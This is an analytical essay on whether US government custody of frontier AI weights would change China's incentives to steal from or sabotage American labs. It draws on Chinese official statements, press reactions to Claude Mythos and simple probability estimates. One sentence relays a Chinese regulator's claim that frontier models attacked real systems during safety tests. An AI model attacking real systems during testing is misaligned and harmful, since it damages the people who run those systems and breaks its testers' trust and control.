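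Pre-positioning also makes later sabotage easier, because a rival that already has access has incurred most of the cost c in the formula for when sabotage is worthwhile. It did so while the penalties were low, and it can put off the dangerous decision to attack until it knows more about what the American project can do. This resembles Schelling's description of an opponent who acts just below the threshold of a commitment.

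The Volt Typhoon hackers broke into both companies and government bodies, and seem to have chosen them for the services they provide. Their choice of victims gives little support to the idea that either private or state ownership keeps attackers away. But private companies run much of America's infrastructure, so they would make up many of the victims even if the hackers preferred government targets. The pattern also does not show how carefully China would treat a classified site.

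A Chinese saboteur might not need to enter the building that holds the weights. Data centers need a lot of electricity, and many need water for cooling. Both often come from the kinds of utilities that Volt Typhoon has entered. A government that kept a model on an isolated network at a guarded site would still have to power it, and although it could install its own generators, a company could do the same.

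## What Beijing already concludes from ties between American labs and the state

By September 2026, China's minister of state security had publicly named two American models, both built by private companies, as threats to China's infrastructure. So the US government may reveal little about how powerful such a model is by putting it on a government server, though it could still reveal something about how it intends to use the model.

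### What Chinese officials have said

The minister, Chen Yixin, runs the agency that Washington links to the Salt Typhoon and Treasury break-ins. Writing in the journal of China's internet regulator, he said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber marked a turning point. He said AI was making it much more efficient to find software flaws and write malware, and easier to turn both into weapons. He called this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, notes that he gave no example of an attack. Chen was also arguing for stronger AI security in China, so he had a reason to stress the danger.

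A year earlier, the security minister had been more worried about foreign governments holding back China's technology industry, which he called the greatest external risk to its cybersecurity (Jiang, 2025, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*). Anthropic introduced Mythos between the two articles, and American newspapers reported in those months that the NSA was using it. This timing suggests that Mythos changed his emphasis, but we can't tell from it whether the model's abilities or the NSA's use of them alarmed him more.

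In September, Wang Lihong, an official at China's internet regulator, listed five AI risks for reporters (孙, 2026, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*). One was that frontier models had become much better at finding flaws and had attacked real systems during safety tests. Another was "technology hegemony", by which Wang meant export controls, unfair test reports about other countries' models, and the spread of foreign values through training data. In that account, Wang did not mention who holds any model's weights.

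Chinese officials' direct accusations against the American state tend to be about hacking and spying. In August, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said the NSA had attacked China's National Time Service Center and prepared to disrupt it (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*). That accusation dates back to 2025 and is unrelated to Mythos.

Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry protested in September after Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology were legitimate targets for American spies. The ministry said he had "ripped off the fig leaf" from American spying. Ellis was describing private companies, so he evidently thinks an AI lab can be worth spying on whether or not a state holds its weights. China is unlikely to hold its own spies to a stricter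 rule. Ellis's remark also makes it harder for Washington to insist, as Obama did in 2015, that stealing from companies is fundamentally different from other spying, although spying on a company to judge a rival country's strength isn't the same as passing its secrets to a competitor.

### Mythos in the Chinese press

In June a reporter for the state-run Global Times wrote that Anthropic had set up Project Glasswing, its program for giving selected organizations access to Mythos, "under the coordination of the US government" (马 (2026), in *防新型网络攻击，中国启动“磐石之盾*, in translation). Anthropic had presented Glasswing as its own program. The reporter may have known something that wasn't public or assumed that a program to protect American infrastructure must involve the state. Either way, the newspaper told its readers that the US government had coordinated Glasswing, even though there was no report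 that the government had custody of the weights.

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, used the most dramatic language, calling Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon", according to OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. He said that without its own Mythos, China would face a second era of "one-way transparency", in which others could see its weaknesses first. Zhou also had a commercial interest in the warning. At the same conference, he launched a tool that 360 says has found 3,432 flaws, of which regulators had confirmed 105, and announced a Chinese alliance to match Glasswing (中华网's *周鸿祎：网络安全面临第二次“单向透明”，中国必须拥有自己的Mythos* (2026)).

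Chinese commentators had been calmer in April, when Anthropic announced the model. Most of the reactions translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* are about business. One writer imagined Anthropic collecting "protection money" from companies that wanted their software checked, and another studied the price list. A third defended the decision to withhold the model. Some Chinese users call Claude "anti-China AI" because of Anthropic's politics, but the country's programmers like it and still use it.

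The gloomiest of these reactions came from analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC. They pointed out that Chinese hospitals, banks and power companies use much of the software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Glasswing members would get help fixing those flaws, while Chinese companies would have to find them on their own. The analysts also expected state hackers to become harder to detect as abilities like Mythos's spread. They were worried about being shut out of a private program, and they wrote before the reports in June that the NSA was exploring offensive uses.

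None of these people is known to advise China's leaders on whether to steal from or sabotage an American lab. Their responses show that educated Chinese people took Mythos seriously from the start, and many first saw it as a product.

### The Cairo Review's argument

The Cairo Review argued in June 2026 that American AI companies and officials are themselves leading China to see the labs as part of the state. Lab leaders warn that frontier AI could enable catastrophic cyber or biological attacks, and some compare it to nuclear weapons. If they are right, the United States has a strong case for keeping advanced chips and models away from China. But a stronger case also gives China more reason to conclude that the labs belong to a national-security project and that talk of safety is a way to hold China back.

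The article is particularly critical of Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for both strict safeguards and an American lead over China. It also lists government ties that would make Beijing's conclusion more natural. A former NSA director joined OpenAI's board. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on their most powerful models. Companies have also moved models into classified systems, which is the only one of these ties that resembles custody. The article expects Beijing to see the government's restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as further support for its conclusion, rather than as a dispute about safety.

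Some Chinese officials and scholars connect American AI policy with containment. In a September essay, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown in AI development, with continued limits on chip sales to China. A foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai describe the Biden-era controls as aimed at the whole process by which China produces frontier AI. These reactions don't show that Chinese officials and scholars think the labs take orders from Washington, since an executive can lobby for containment on his own initiative.

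The Cairo Review also claims that Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, and the presence of the company's engineers inside the NSA, as proof that Washington won't let a company's values constrain it. This is plausible, but the article names none of these analysts, so we can't tell how close they are to decision-makers. One could also conclude from the fight that Anthropic isn't simply an arm of the state, because it was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms, even if refusing was expensive. Some Chinese technology writers sympathized with the company.

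### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026 Beijing got fresh evidence of how closely American labs and the government work together. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

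The companies' own account is more limited. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and kept their methods secret. They didn't mention a pause, and they endorsed the argument that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

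The NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

Two private companies had announced only days earlier that they held findings any codebreaker would want. Any account of how Chinese officials interpreted the news is therefore a guess, but they could easily infer that the NSA, which breaks codes, would be interested. A Chinese intelligence service now has a better reason to break into those companies than it had in November, even though nobody has reported that the American government took custody of anything.

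If the US government has been secretly holding back models for months, Chinese officials have less reason to believe its assurance that it doesn't also hold the weights. Some of the suspicion that state custody would cause may therefore arise even without custody.

### How China treats its own labs

Chinese officials may also judge American labs by the case they know best, their own government's dealings with Chinese labs. The Cairo Review calls these dealings "state steering". Beijing can make a private lab serve national purposes without owning it by allocating computing power, requiring companies to register their models, directing state-owned firms to work with them, and giving informal instructions that a company would be unwise to ignore. In October 2026 it also drafted export controls on AI technology, and DeepSeek's staff have reportedly faced limits on foreign travel. Governments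 don't usually restrict commercial goods and employees they consider ordinary.

An official used to this system might doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI is meaningfully independent, and would see moving the weights from a company's server to a government one as a formality. This is only an inference, but Chinese analysts who have followed the Anthropic dispute know that American companies can sue the government and argue with it in public, which few Chinese companies would try.

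The Cairo Review observes that Americans make the same mistake in reverse when they treat Chinese labs as already nationalized. It says there is no evidence that those labs are deeply involved in China's military industry. American officials disagree, at least about DeepSeek, which they say has willingly helped the Chinese military. Each government seems more ready to see state involvement in the other's companies than in its own.

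Beijing also has reasons not to take over its labs outright. It needs the competition between them, and it needs their researchers, who might leave. According to the article, Beijing would likely consider stronger measures if, for example, American labs crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private companies whose aims differed from the state's. Even then, it would probably begin with tighter licensing and compulsory government access. So an American national project might lead China to tighten control over its own labs, which would be much less dangerous than an attack on American ones.

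### What each form of custody would add

State custody could hardly raise China's estimate of Mythos's value any further, but it might raise the estimate for a secret model, which Chinese experts can't compare with their own models. According to Lohn, Chinese models tend to be about half a year behind the American leaders, so Chinese experts can often make that comparison when an American model is released.

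American intentions are harder to judge, and the form of custody affects how China judges them. In the earlier example, China would lose 200 if the United States exploited a decisive advantage, and a takeover of the leading lab raised China's estimate of that chance from 40% to 60%. That increase would be reasonable if Chinese officials thought a takeover was 2.25 times as likely under an American government that meant to exploit its advantage as under one that didn't, which would move the odds from 2:3 to 3:2.

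If the US government held a small copy of a model's weights for safety testing, China would learn almost nothing about whether that government was aggressive or cautious, because either kind would want to test a dangerous model. The same copy in an NSA building would be more ambiguous, because testers there could also use it for hacking.

Putting a model on a classified network is a somewhat stronger sign of an aggressive government. If Chinese officials thought it 1.2 times as likely under an aggressive government as under any other, their estimate of the chance that they face one would rise from 40% to about 44%, and the harm they expected to avoid by stopping the project would rise from 80 to 89. They already know from Los Alamos's announcement that American weapons scientists run OpenAI's o3 on a classified network, so they would learn even less from a second such model.

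A publicly declared national project could plausibly have the larger effect, since a government that only wanted safe or useful AI would have less need for one. But the effect also depends on what China believed beforehand. If it already put the chance of exploitation at 80%, the same takeover would raise that only to 90% and increase the expected harm by 20 instead of 40. Custody would then add less to China's fear because China was already more afraid.

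The U.S. government has also said some of this publicly. President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News, and has since put the director of national intelligence in charge of a "Super Intelligence Task Force", according to VandeHei. In November 2025 he launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up science by combining AI with the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. His order compared the program to the Manhattan Project but did not take over any AI lab. A Chinese official could read it as just a research program or as the start of something larger.

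The Chinese statements above are about hacking, export controls and particular models, so they are poor evidence of how Beijing interprets the Genesis Mission or the congressional commission's call for an AI Manhattan Project. They are even weaker evidence of what would make China attack. An official who calls Mythos a threat in a journal may want better defenses, a bigger budget or a stolen copy. The people who would choose between theft and sabotage also have good reason not to discuss their thinking in public.
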